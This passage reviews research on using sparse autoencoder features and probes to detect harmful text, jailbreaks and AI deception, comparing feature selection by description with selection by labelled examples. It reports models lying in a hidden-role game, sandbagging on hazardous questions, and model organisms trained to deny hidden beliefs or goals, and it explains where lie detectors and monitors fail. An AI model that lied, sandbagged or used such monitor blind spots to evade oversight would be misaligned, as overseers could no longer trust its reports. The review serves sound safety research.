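The described feature and SAE-A come from the same dictionary, so the difference between 0.695 and 0.917 is due entirely to which feature the researchers picked. In most cases the SAE had a feature that separated the examples well, but it was not the one with the matching description. A feature that fired on 39% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones would score 0.695.

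In one respect, AxBench also makes choosing features by description easier than it is in practice. A safety team has to guess which description matches the harm it has in mind, but AxBench uses the feature's description, word for word, as the concept, so the feature only has to do what its description says.

Choosing features by description averaged 0.645 on the 9B model and 0.745 on the 2B model, while SAE-A scored about 0.92 on both. The 9B dictionaries have about 131,000 features and the 2B ones about 16,000, so the drop fits the finding by Puri and colleagues that features in a larger SAE are harder to describe. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

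Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result to the quality of the descriptions, most of which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. They say Neuronpedia's pipeline tends to describe features by particular tokens and miss abstract concepts. Newer explainers might narrow the gap. The pooling rule could also have affected the result. The paper describes it as the maximum over tokens in one place and the mean in another, and a mean would dilute a feature that fires strongly on a single word.

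Positive examples are rare in real text, so Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples to reduce the share of positives to about 1%, then compared F1 scores. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and features chosen by description still did poorly.

The 144 training examples for a concept cost less than one US cent to generate. If a language model can write realistic examples of a harm, choosing features by description saves very little. It saves more when language models portray the harm badly or refuse to write about it.

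### What the synthetic text leaves open

The bag-of-words classifier scored almost as well as SAE-A, so most of the test can be solved from vocabulary alone. A language model told to include a concept in a text tends to name it, so a set of threats generated this way would contain few veiled ones. All the detectors in the table might score lower on veiled threats.

A classifier can also gain accuracy by recognising GPT-4o mini's style, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their bag-of-words classifier exploits statistical biases in generated text. SAE-A could benefit in the same way if one of the SAE's features responds to a phrase that GPT-4o mini overuses.

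The hard negatives offer some protection, because GPT-4o mini wrote them too and a feature that detects its style would fire on them. But they appear only in the test set, so nothing in the training set discourages choosing such a feature. The described feature gets no benefit from style, since nobody chose it using these examples. Some of the 0.222 gap may therefore reflect how the researchers made the data. An AUROC computed against the hard negatives alone would give a fairer estimate of the gap.

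Another limit is that the concepts are a sample of everything in the dictionaries, including programming syntax and place names, and few of them concern harms. A team that chooses among several plausible descriptions and tries each feature on a few sentences should also do better than one that picks a single feature by its description without testing it.

### Better names for features, tested by steering

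AxBench also measures steering, or changing a model's activations so that it writes about a concept. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The described features averaged 0.165, while prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. They named features using class-labelled data instead of the published descriptions. Their data are posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, and the class labels are the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions.

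For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share is above a threshold $\tau$, they count the post as a positive prediction. They then score every pairing of a feature and a tag with a calibrated F1:

$$F1^{c} = \max_{\tau} \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a share that the researchers fix in advance. The result is the F1 score that the feature would have if the tag occurred in a share $\pi_0$ of posts. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so F1 scores for a common tag and a rare one can't be compared fairly.

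Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". The fraction in front of $FP$ is then about 10, so each false positive counts ten times, which changes the best threshold for this invented feature:

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
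| High | 40 | 2 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

They found the low value of $\pi_0$ by trial and error. They attribute this to users often leaving out tags for side topics. A post about PhD applications may mention Europe without having the tag "Europe", and a high threshold restricts the match to posts that are mostly about the topic. A safety team could instead use the formula with $\pi_0$ set to the share of harmful messages it expects in real traffic, so that the ranking penalises false alarms about as heavily as they would hurt the monitor's precision.

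Jørgensen and Hansen dropped pairs whose tag had fewer than 50 posts or whose feature had little measured effect on the model's output. They kept the 50 best remaining pairs and steered Gemma 2 9B by holding each feature at a fixed value. On several forums, the average score came close to the roughly 0.6 that AxBench reported on this model for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. In AxBench, features chosen by their descriptions had scored 0.19 and 0.14 at the two layers tested. Jørgensen and Hansen got similarly low scores when they steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia descriptions. Prompting scored higher than all of these methods.

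The new names do not account for all the improvement. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, which suggests the tags are simpler concepts for the model to write about. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so the method partly works by finding features that are easier to steer with. The SAEs and the steering rule also differ from AxBench's.

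Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. The method also did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well.

A feature can be good at steering and bad at detection, or the reverse, which is the larger problem for a monitor. In AxBench, replacing the described feature with SAE-A raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. The raw-activation probe was among the best detectors but scored only 0.098 on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found evidence that class labels can produce better names for features than the published descriptions, but they tested only steering, not how well those features detect the same topics in new text.

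### A comparison on safety data

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of selection on safety data, though they used the features to choose 2,400 examples for fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests. Half of the examples are harmful prompts, and the other half derive from prompts that look harmful but are not. For each half, they selected prompts that together activated as many safety-related features as possible.

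In the main version, a feature counted as safety-related if it fired more often on the safety data than on ordinary instructions. In the alternative version, they used the 11,470 features that DeepSeek had picked from the descriptions. They fine-tuned two models on each set of examples and tested them on nine benchmarks:

| Model | Features chosen by | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
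|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Examples | 95.6% | 72.3% | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Descriptions | 95.6% | 60.9% | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Examples | 90.3% | 84.1% | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Descriptions | 91.1% | 81.2% | 85.9 |

The two lists of features worked about equally well on harmful requests, but the models trained with the description-based list refused more harmless requests, especially the Llama model. Li and colleagues suggest that the descriptions identified features suited to selecting harmful prompts but not to selecting prompts that only look harmful.

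The evidence is indirect, because a fine-tuned model's refusals depend on many things besides the features used to pick its training data. The difference was also small on Qwen3.5. Still, the weakness appeared on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and such requests also cause many of a monitor's false alarms. A description such as "references to weapons" applies equally to a request for help with an attack and a question about a museum exhibit.

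### Ranking formulas and NExT-Guard

Once a team has class labels, it has to decide how to score the features. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simple formula to build a detector from selected features. The detector checks text as a model generates it and can stop the model mid-response.

The method starts from complete prompts and responses with the class labels "safe" and "unsafe". For each text, it records the highest activation of every feature on any token, a step known as max-pooling. It then computes a standardised mean difference for each feature:

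$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of those highest activations in each class and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The method keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. As new text arrives, it computes a weighted sum of their activations $v_j$ at each token $t$,

$$c_t = \sum_{j} s_j\, v_j(t)$$

and raises an alarm when $c_t$ passes a threshold.

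Dividing by the standard deviations can change which feature comes out on top. Take two invented features and their highest activations on four threats and four harmless messages:

| Feature | Threats | Harmless messages | Raw mean difference | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4.0 | 0.38 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2.07 |

Feature A ranks first by raw difference because of one very strong activation, although it misses three of the four threats. Feature B ranks first by standardised difference, and a threshold of 1.5 on B would separate the four threats from the other four messages. However, the weighted sum uses unstandardised activations. If both features were among the 32, A could still contribute up to 0.385 × 20 = 7.7, almost as much as B's maximum of 2.07 × 4 = 8.3.

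The formula also tends to rank narrow features low, even when they raise hardly any false alarms. Suppose a feature always fires at the same strength, on a share $r$ of threats and a share $f$ of harmless messages. Its standardised difference is

$$s = \frac{r - f}{\sqrt{r(1-r)} + \sqrt{f(1-f)}}$$

Li and colleagues rank features by a difference in log-odds instead. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

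$$\text{score} = \log\frac{r}{1-r} - \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

The two formulas put these invented features in opposite orders:

| Feature | Fires on threats | Fires on harmless messages | Standardised difference | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of arson | 10% | 0.01% | 0.32 | 7.0 |
| Angry language | 70% | 30% | 0.44 | 1.7 |

The second feature would not work on its own as a monitor for rare threats, because it would flag nearly a third of all harmless messages. The arson feature would work much better, combined with features for other threats such as stabbing and shooting. Splitting and absorption often divide a harm among narrow features, so a ranking by standardised difference may miss them unless the team ranks features separately for each type of threat.

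Under the log-odds formula, the score of a feature that never fires on the harmless sample depends mostly on the small constant, so a feature that fired on a few harmful prompts by chance can rank near the top. Confounds in the data are a problem for both formulas. Li and colleagues' list included a feature described as "Roles and positions within academia and research", because harmful prompts often ask the model to play an academic and the ordinary instructions in their data rarely do. Their highest-ranked examples also include a feature for the legal implications of copying media, just above one for biological weapons.

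Fang and colleagues tested NExT-Guard on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a language model that the Qwen team had already trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They compared the detector with the model's own verdicts, using F1 as a percentage:

| Test set | Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | NExT-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts: Aegis | 75.0 | 88.9 |
| Prompts: Aegis 2.0 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Prompts: SimpleSafetyTests | 96.9 | 99.5 |
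| **Prompts: average** | **84.4** | **90.8** |
| Responses: SafeRLHF | 63.2 | 88.8 |
| Responses: BeaverTails | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Responses: Aegis 2.0 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| **Responses: average** | **77.7** | **84.3** |

The higher average on responses comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two response sets, NExT-Guard did slightly worse than the model it reads. Fang and colleagues selected the features with examples from the training portions of existing safety datasets, so the detector may reflect those datasets' definitions of "unsafe", which can differ from the policy Qwen3Guard learned.

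Qwen3Guard's training had already taught it to represent the difference between safe and unsafe text, which made classifying with its features easier than it would be in an ordinary chat model. Fang and colleagues also ran the method on plain Qwen3-8B, which has no such training. With SAEs from the middle and later layers, the method reached F1 scores of about 80 to 85 on Aegis 2.0, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, but it scored far lower with an SAE from an early layer.

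They call the method "training-free" because it doesn't adjust any weights by gradient descent, but it uses class labels at every step of selecting features, without using their descriptions. A more elaborate version, which gave 10,000 features to a random forest classifier, did slightly worse, averaging 90.4 and 82.0.

The paper compares NExT-Guard with 14 other safety classifiers, but not with a probe trained on the same raw Qwen3Guard activations and class labels. The results therefore show that 32 features chosen with class labels can make a good detector, but not that the SAE added anything a probe would have lacked.

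### Pairs that differ only in the relevant way

Better examples can reduce the confounds that affect rankings. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) use pairs of prompts in a defence called CC-Delta. Each pair consists of a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, for instance by telling it to play a character without rules.

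The method compares only the tokens of the request, which are the same in both prompts. For each feature, it averages the activations over those $T$ tokens and takes the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{z}_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the feature's activation on token $t$ when the request stands alone, and $\tilde{z}_t$ is its activation on the same token inside the jailbreak. CC-Delta discards features that change in more than 95% of pairs, since they probably respond to the jailbreak's template. It tests whether each remaining feature shifts consistently in one direction, corrects for the tens of thousands of tests, and ranks the features that pass by

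$$R = \frac{|\operatorname{median}(d)|}{\operatorname{std}(d) + \epsilon}$$

It then steers the model by shifting the top features back towards their values without the jailbreak.

Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to steer with SAEs, including AxBench, had weak results because they selected only a handful of features and may have relied too heavily on automatic descriptions to judge a feature's relevance. The paper does not test this explanation head-to-head. In their own experiments, effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of features.

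A search for "harmful request" would also be a poor fit for CC-Delta, which needs features whose activity on a request changes because of the text around it. The request is equally harmful in both prompts, so a feature that fires on its subject may hardly change between them. Descriptions based on short excerpts are unlikely to mention how the surrounding text affects a feature.

Assogba and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test how much each step of the selection contributes. When they compared whole prompts instead of matching tokens, the defence reduced the model's general usefulness more for the same gain in safety. The same happened when they kept the matching but ranked features by the size of the change instead of using statistical tests. When they removed both steps, the model became safe but lost much of its usefulness.

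The result concerns steering, but a detector could use pairs in the same way. One pair could be "I'm coming to your house tonight and I'm bringing a knife" and "I'm coming to your house tonight and I'm bringing a cake". A feature that responds to visits or to the word "tonight" would cancel out. A third version, "I'm coming to your house tonight and I'm bringing a knife for the bread", would help exclude features that respond to any knife.

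### Few examples, and reading after ranking

Ranking features by labelled examples becomes unreliable when examples are scarce, which is when descriptions looked most attractive. Suppose a company has ten real cases of a rare harm and ranks 16,384 features on those and ten harmless messages. A useless feature that put the 20 messages in random order would have about one chance in 9,700 of reaching an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The company should therefore expect one or two useless features to score that high by chance, or about 13 if it ranks 131,072 features.

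Real features are off on most text, so many examples tie and such flukes are less common, but the problem remains for features that fire in many messages. More examples greatly reduce the problem. With AxBench's 72 examples of each class, the best of 16,384 useless features would reach an AUROC of only about 0.7.

Reading about the top features is an easy way to catch flukes. If one of the best detectors of threats turns out to fire on the word "Tuesday", its high score is probably an accident of the sample. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines ranking and reading in this way to study reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which annotators chose one and rejected the other, mostly on grounds of safety.

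They first add up each feature's activity over all chosen responses, $h^+$, and over all rejected ones, $h^-$. The contrast score is

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. It stops a feature with very little activity from getting an extreme score. A feature with $h^+ = 3$ and $h^- = 1$ would score 0.5 without $C$, but only 0.02 if $C$ is 100.

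Shi and colleagues then have GPT-4o rate the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, on a scale of 1 to 5. They show it tokens on which each feature fires, with the activations and surrounding text, rather than a stored description. They keep only the features rated 5, which are 32 of the 16,384.

On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and the human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. GPT-4o also rated the 100 features with the strongest contrast much higher than 100 random ones, so the ranking finds features that look relevant to safety.

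Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to score preference pairs, not to detect harmful text. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 5% of pairs that scored highest and retrained a small reward model, its safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score on ordinary chat did not fall. Swapping a random 5% barely changed the safety score, so the features did identify pairs that matter for safety. Shi and colleagues varied the layer, the dictionary size and the number of features, but they never left out GPT-4o's rating, so the rating's contribution is unknown.

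Their examples also show why "relevant to safety" is too loose a criterion for choosing a detector's features. The top rating covers both unsafe content and refusals to produce it. GPT-4o's explanation of feature 11702 emphasises respect, consent and the avoidance of harm, yet the contrast score puts it among the features associated with rejected responses. This may be because some rejected responses are themselves refusals. In one example pair, a user asked for tips on a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected response refused on grounds of safety. A harm detector that included this feature would flag refusals.

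A reviewer who chooses features by reading their descriptions can also reject useful ones. A reviewer would probably have rejected the "unknown" feature that caught the most transit-related text in Anthropic's test. It is safer to test the detector on held-out examples both with and without the rejected features. If they improve recall without adding false alarms on hard negatives, they are worth keeping even if their descriptions are obscure.

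## Testing features described as deception

Threats of violence usually contain words about weapons or injury, so a feature that responds to the topic of violence will catch many of them. Lies are harder to detect this way because they rarely mention lying. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) give the example of an AI system that runs a smartphone app and whose instructions include a log of an incident in which the app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive reply begins "No, there haven't been any unusual incidents recently," which would be true if the log had recorded no incidents.

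Deception as a topic and deception as behaviour can therefore occur separately:

| | The model is honest | The model lies |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about deception | It summarises a novel about a swindler | It falsely swears that it has never misled the user |
| The text does not mention deception | It reports no incidents, and the log is clean | It reports no incidents, but the log records one |

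A feature for the topic of deception fires in the first row, while a monitor for lies needs a feature that fires in the right-hand column. Templeton and colleagues drew the same distinction when they warned that knowing about lies is different from lying.

The standard pipeline for writing descriptions favours topic features. It uses text that the model reads but didn't write, so any lies in the text are someone else's, and a 32-token excerpt rarely includes both a lie and the fact it contradicts. If a feature responded to the model's own false statements, the excerpts given to the explainer might be ordinary sentences with no visible link to deception.

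### The Secret Agenda

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features described as deception fire when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have secret loyalties. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win immediately if the others elect the Leader president.

The model receives the rules and a pre-written transcript of the first five rounds, and learns that it is the Fascist Leader. It starts playing in the sixth round, when three players nominate it for president. Two players ask whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and one of them adds that silence will count as an admission. The model then has to give a speech. Lying in speeches is against the rules, but nobody enforces this and the new president can pardon it.

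All 38 models in the study lied at least once. DeLeeuw and colleagues report the lowest rate for Grok 3, which lied in 2 of 10 trials. Models also lied in versions without political terms, such as one with snails and slugs.

To look for signs of these lies inside a model, the researchers searched a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". These are the features they name:

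| Feature | Description | Activity when the model lied |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |

The last four were also inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier study, in which a simulated stockbroker hides insider trading from its managers.

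DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from the company Goodfire. They chose more than 100 features by hand, including ones for deception, scheming and identity, and adjusted them on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). The model, whose secret role was leader of the slugs, still claimed to be a snail, and it lied with "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at both extremes. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

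There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text barely coherent. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilt-ridden confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. Changing identity features often made the model just repeat "I am" or "Who is".

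### The missing honest games

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that methods relying on automatic descriptions fail to detect or control deceptive behaviour. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a few features with relevant descriptions were mostly inactive in one game. They do not report how many lies they checked or what share of them activated each feature. An appendix also lists features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", but it is unclear whether this means they were found by the keyword search or were active during the lies.

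The number of games is also small, ranging from 2 to 30 per model. A model that lies in one game out of ten has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 games, but a 19% chance in two. Whether a model lied at least once is therefore a poor measure of how often it lies.

A larger problem is the lack of comparison games in which the model tells the truth. A natural control would use the same transcript but make the model a Liberal, so that "I am a Liberal" is true. Without one, there is no way to know whether feature 5665 detects lies. The prompt describes hidden roles and secret loyalties, so a feature that responds to secrecy might fire whether or not the model is lying.

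The inactive features could also be more useful than they look. Suppose feature 5665 fires in 95% of both lying and honest games, while feature 14971 fires in 10% of lying games and no honest ones. Then 5665 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Feature 14971 has an AUROC of only 0.55, but it produces no false alarms, and a team could combine it with features that detect other lies.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a game in which two of the seven players are impostors, who secretly kill the others. The other five are crewmates, who almost never lie and so serve as a control. The models receive the rules but no examples of deception. To choose SAE features, the researchers compared a model's activity on factual questions when it was told to pretend to be honest with its activity when it was told to pretend to be dishonest. Two features chosen this way distinguished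 impostors from crewmates well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less.

Even with honest players, a detector can respond to something other than lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained a raw-activation probe on Microsoft's Phi-4. It reached an AUROC of 0.984 when the input was only a player's speech, without the player's role or reasoning. This input did not identify the impostors, so the probe was probably responding to how they talk.

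The Secret Agenda game poses a different problem because its instructions tell the model to play "ruthlessly to win" and to care only about winning. Claiming to be a Liberal is then much like bluffing in poker, and the model may not process it as it would a lie to a user. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make claims about spontaneous deception because of this wording.

The steering failures add little evidence about detection. The detection test used Gemma and the steering test used Llama, so they involved different features. In AxBench, some of the best detectors were poor at steering, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

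### The insider-trading comparison

DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast these failures with a second experiment, in which they ignored the descriptions. They wrote 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information. They classified Llama 70B's replies as "engagement" if the model made the trade, "helpful" if it found the trade but did not make it, and "refusal" otherwise. They then ranked features by the difference in average activation between engagement and refusal.

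Heatmaps of the top features showed different patterns for the two groups. The groups also formed separate clusters in t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tend to place similar points close together. The researchers took this as evidence that SAE activity contains a useful signal missing from the descriptions.

The features were not tested on new prompts. The heatmaps show the same data used to choose the features from a dictionary of about 65,000, so some difference between the groups was guaranteed.

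The class labels also record whether the model made the trade, not whether it lied. In the earlier stockbroker study, the model deceived its manager afterwards by hiding the reason for the trade. Here, a model that openly admitted to insider trading would still be labelled "engagement".

The four top features the paper lists are described as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". If the activations include the reply, an order to buy shares would naturally activate some of these. If the activations come from the prompt alone, the features may reflect which phrases made the model more likely to trade. The class labels apparently come from the 70B model, yet an SAE for an 8B model also separated the groups. This suggests that the difference is visible in the text, and that a classifier based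 on word counts might do just as well.

### Steering against sandbagging

Another steering experiment in 2025 used the same Goodfire SAE to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The results were slightly more encouraging. One feature in the SAE is described as "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage".

The experimenters used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% correctly under a normal prompt and 15.6% under a prompt telling it to sandbag. They then steered the sandbagging model with 15 hand-picked features, one at a time, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

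$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{steered}} - a_{\text{sandbagging}}}{a_{\text{normal}} - a_{\text{sandbagging}}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct answers. If steering raised accuracy to 37.1%, for example, recovery would be 0.5.

Some features related to sandbagging or awareness of being tested did about as well as features for expertise and truthfulness, and better than unrelated ones. But turning up a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, while a feature for emphasising accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect. A sentence assuring the model that it was not being evaluated also worked.

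Steering may have produced part of the recovery simply by disrupting the model. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random would score 25%, which counts as a recovery of 0.22. Earlier studies recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model, but this experiment did not compare its results with steering in a random direction. It therefore gives only weak evidence that the descriptions identified the features responsible for sandbagging.

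### Described features against trained probes

Cundy and Gleave tested more directly whether descriptions help to detect lies. They searched the descriptions of published SAE features for strings such as "lie" and "deceit", and kept 1,598 features. For each reply, they computed the maximum, minimum and mean activation of each feature, or 4,794 numbers in total. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers with class labels, and compared it with a raw-activation probe that used only the last token.

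Cundy and Gleave used DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. With 3,250 labelled examples, the raw-activation probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 and the SAE probe 0.903. They thought the described features might have an advantage when labels were scarce, but the raw-activation probe was also much better with 300 examples.

An AUROC of 0.903 shows that these features contain information about whether a reply is deceptive. It does not show that choosing features by their descriptions produced this score, because the test did not compare them with 1,598 random features. Other language models wrote the replies, so the model was reading deceptive text rather than producing it. Cundy and Gleave found that even the raw-activation probe relied partly on a reply's wording, and that changing the wording could make the probe misclassify the reply.

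Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one of the best-known deception probes on raw activations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the method. A model receives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by part of a factual statement. The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received from its activations on a few tokens of the statement. The probe's score for a new reply is the average of its scores on the reply's tokens.

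The original study reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues replicated it, they found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%, meaning the probe would miss more than a quarter of the lies. That is still a strong result for a probe trained on such simple examples.

Researchers can also use class labels to find individual SAE features that respond to instructions to deceive. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picked the two features in each layer whose activity differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. In two of the layers, these features separated the two kinds of input with little overlap. But the features may respond to the instruction itself, in which case they would not detect a model that lies without being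 told to.

These results suggest that searching the descriptions misses some useful features. The size of the loss is unknown because no experiment has compared features chosen by description with features chosen by class labels on the same SAE and the same lies.

### Features and raw activations on Liars' Bench

If the main problem were that SAEs lose information about deception, probes on raw activations should do much better than SAE probes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the two on Gemma 2 27B. They trained both on 1,000 DolusChat examples and tested them on four kinds of lie from the Liars' Bench collection (Kretschmar et al., 2025).

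For an estimate of what was achievable, they also trained probes on half of each test set and evaluated them on the other half. These probes read the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression:

| Lie | Raw, trained on DolusChat | SAE, trained on DolusChat | Raw, trained on the same kind of lie | SAE, trained on the same kind of lie |
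|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a false claim about itself, as instructed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows hazardous information | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE probes did nearly as well as the raw-activation probes in every row. Training on a different kind of lie reduced performance far more than using SAE features did. On this evidence, the SAE is not the main weakness, although the study tested only one layer and one dictionary.

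Scores below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe on raw activations of Mistral Small 3.1 24B scored 0.13 on the last kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues found a similar score, 0.12, for Llama 3.3 70B in the original benchmark. They suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite direction from an ordinary fabrication. The probe may instead be responding to signs of wrongdoing, since the honest reply in this test admits to knowing something dangerous, while the lie may sound like a polite refusal.

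### Whether deception is one concept

Both kinds of detector may fail on new lies because a model can represent different types of deception differently. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* cites work by Natarajan and colleagues (2026) that found such differences, though the representations of some types overlap heavily. Where the representations differ, even an ideal feature for one type would miss others.

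Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested how well detection transfers between types of deception. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models lied about their reasoning, denied abilities, or changed correct answers to agree with a user. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, rather than training probes, to read a transcript and answer whether the model in it had lied.

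On the types of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On held-out types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Transfer depended on surface similarity. For example, training on cases where the model denied being able to draw pictures with text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, because both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

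The class labels may also be part of the problem. GPT-5 changed about 25% of them when it checked them with full information about each case. A model that changes its answer after a user disagrees may have lied to please the user, or it may have been unsure. When a model plays a company spokesperson, its beliefs may change with the role. A model may also give a wrong explanation for an answer because it has no access to the real cause. Hopkins and colleagues offer these as possible reasons for the failure to generalise. A detector trained on such cases could learn to recognise agreement or role-play instead of lying.

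Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found a similar problem in guessing games and stock-trading tests, where some behaviour looked deceptive even though the expected mechanism was absent. In other experiments, what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

To obtain more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, which are models with a known flaw built in for research. In one type, the model believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine form, *contente*, which is evidence that it holds the belief. It also states the belief in its written reasoning before the denial.

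Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these models and on models that a prompt had told to lie. They trained each detector separately for every model. These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
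| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked many trained lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the alarm threshold had been set on ordinary text and no longer suited these models. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

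More varied training data may solve part of the problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, mostly with lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation. They tested whether the probes could also detect lies that can be identified only by knowing what the model believes. Their strongest type of probe reads several layers and tokens at once. It scores the model's activations after a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the score for the answer "Yes" with the score for "No".

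The researchers tested the probe on eight model organisms' denials of their hidden goals. Seven of the organisms came from Cooney and colleagues' study. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately fails at mathematics. The researchers had removed unclear cases by checking the organisms' written reasoning, which probably made the test easier. Simply measuring how likely the model was to admit the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

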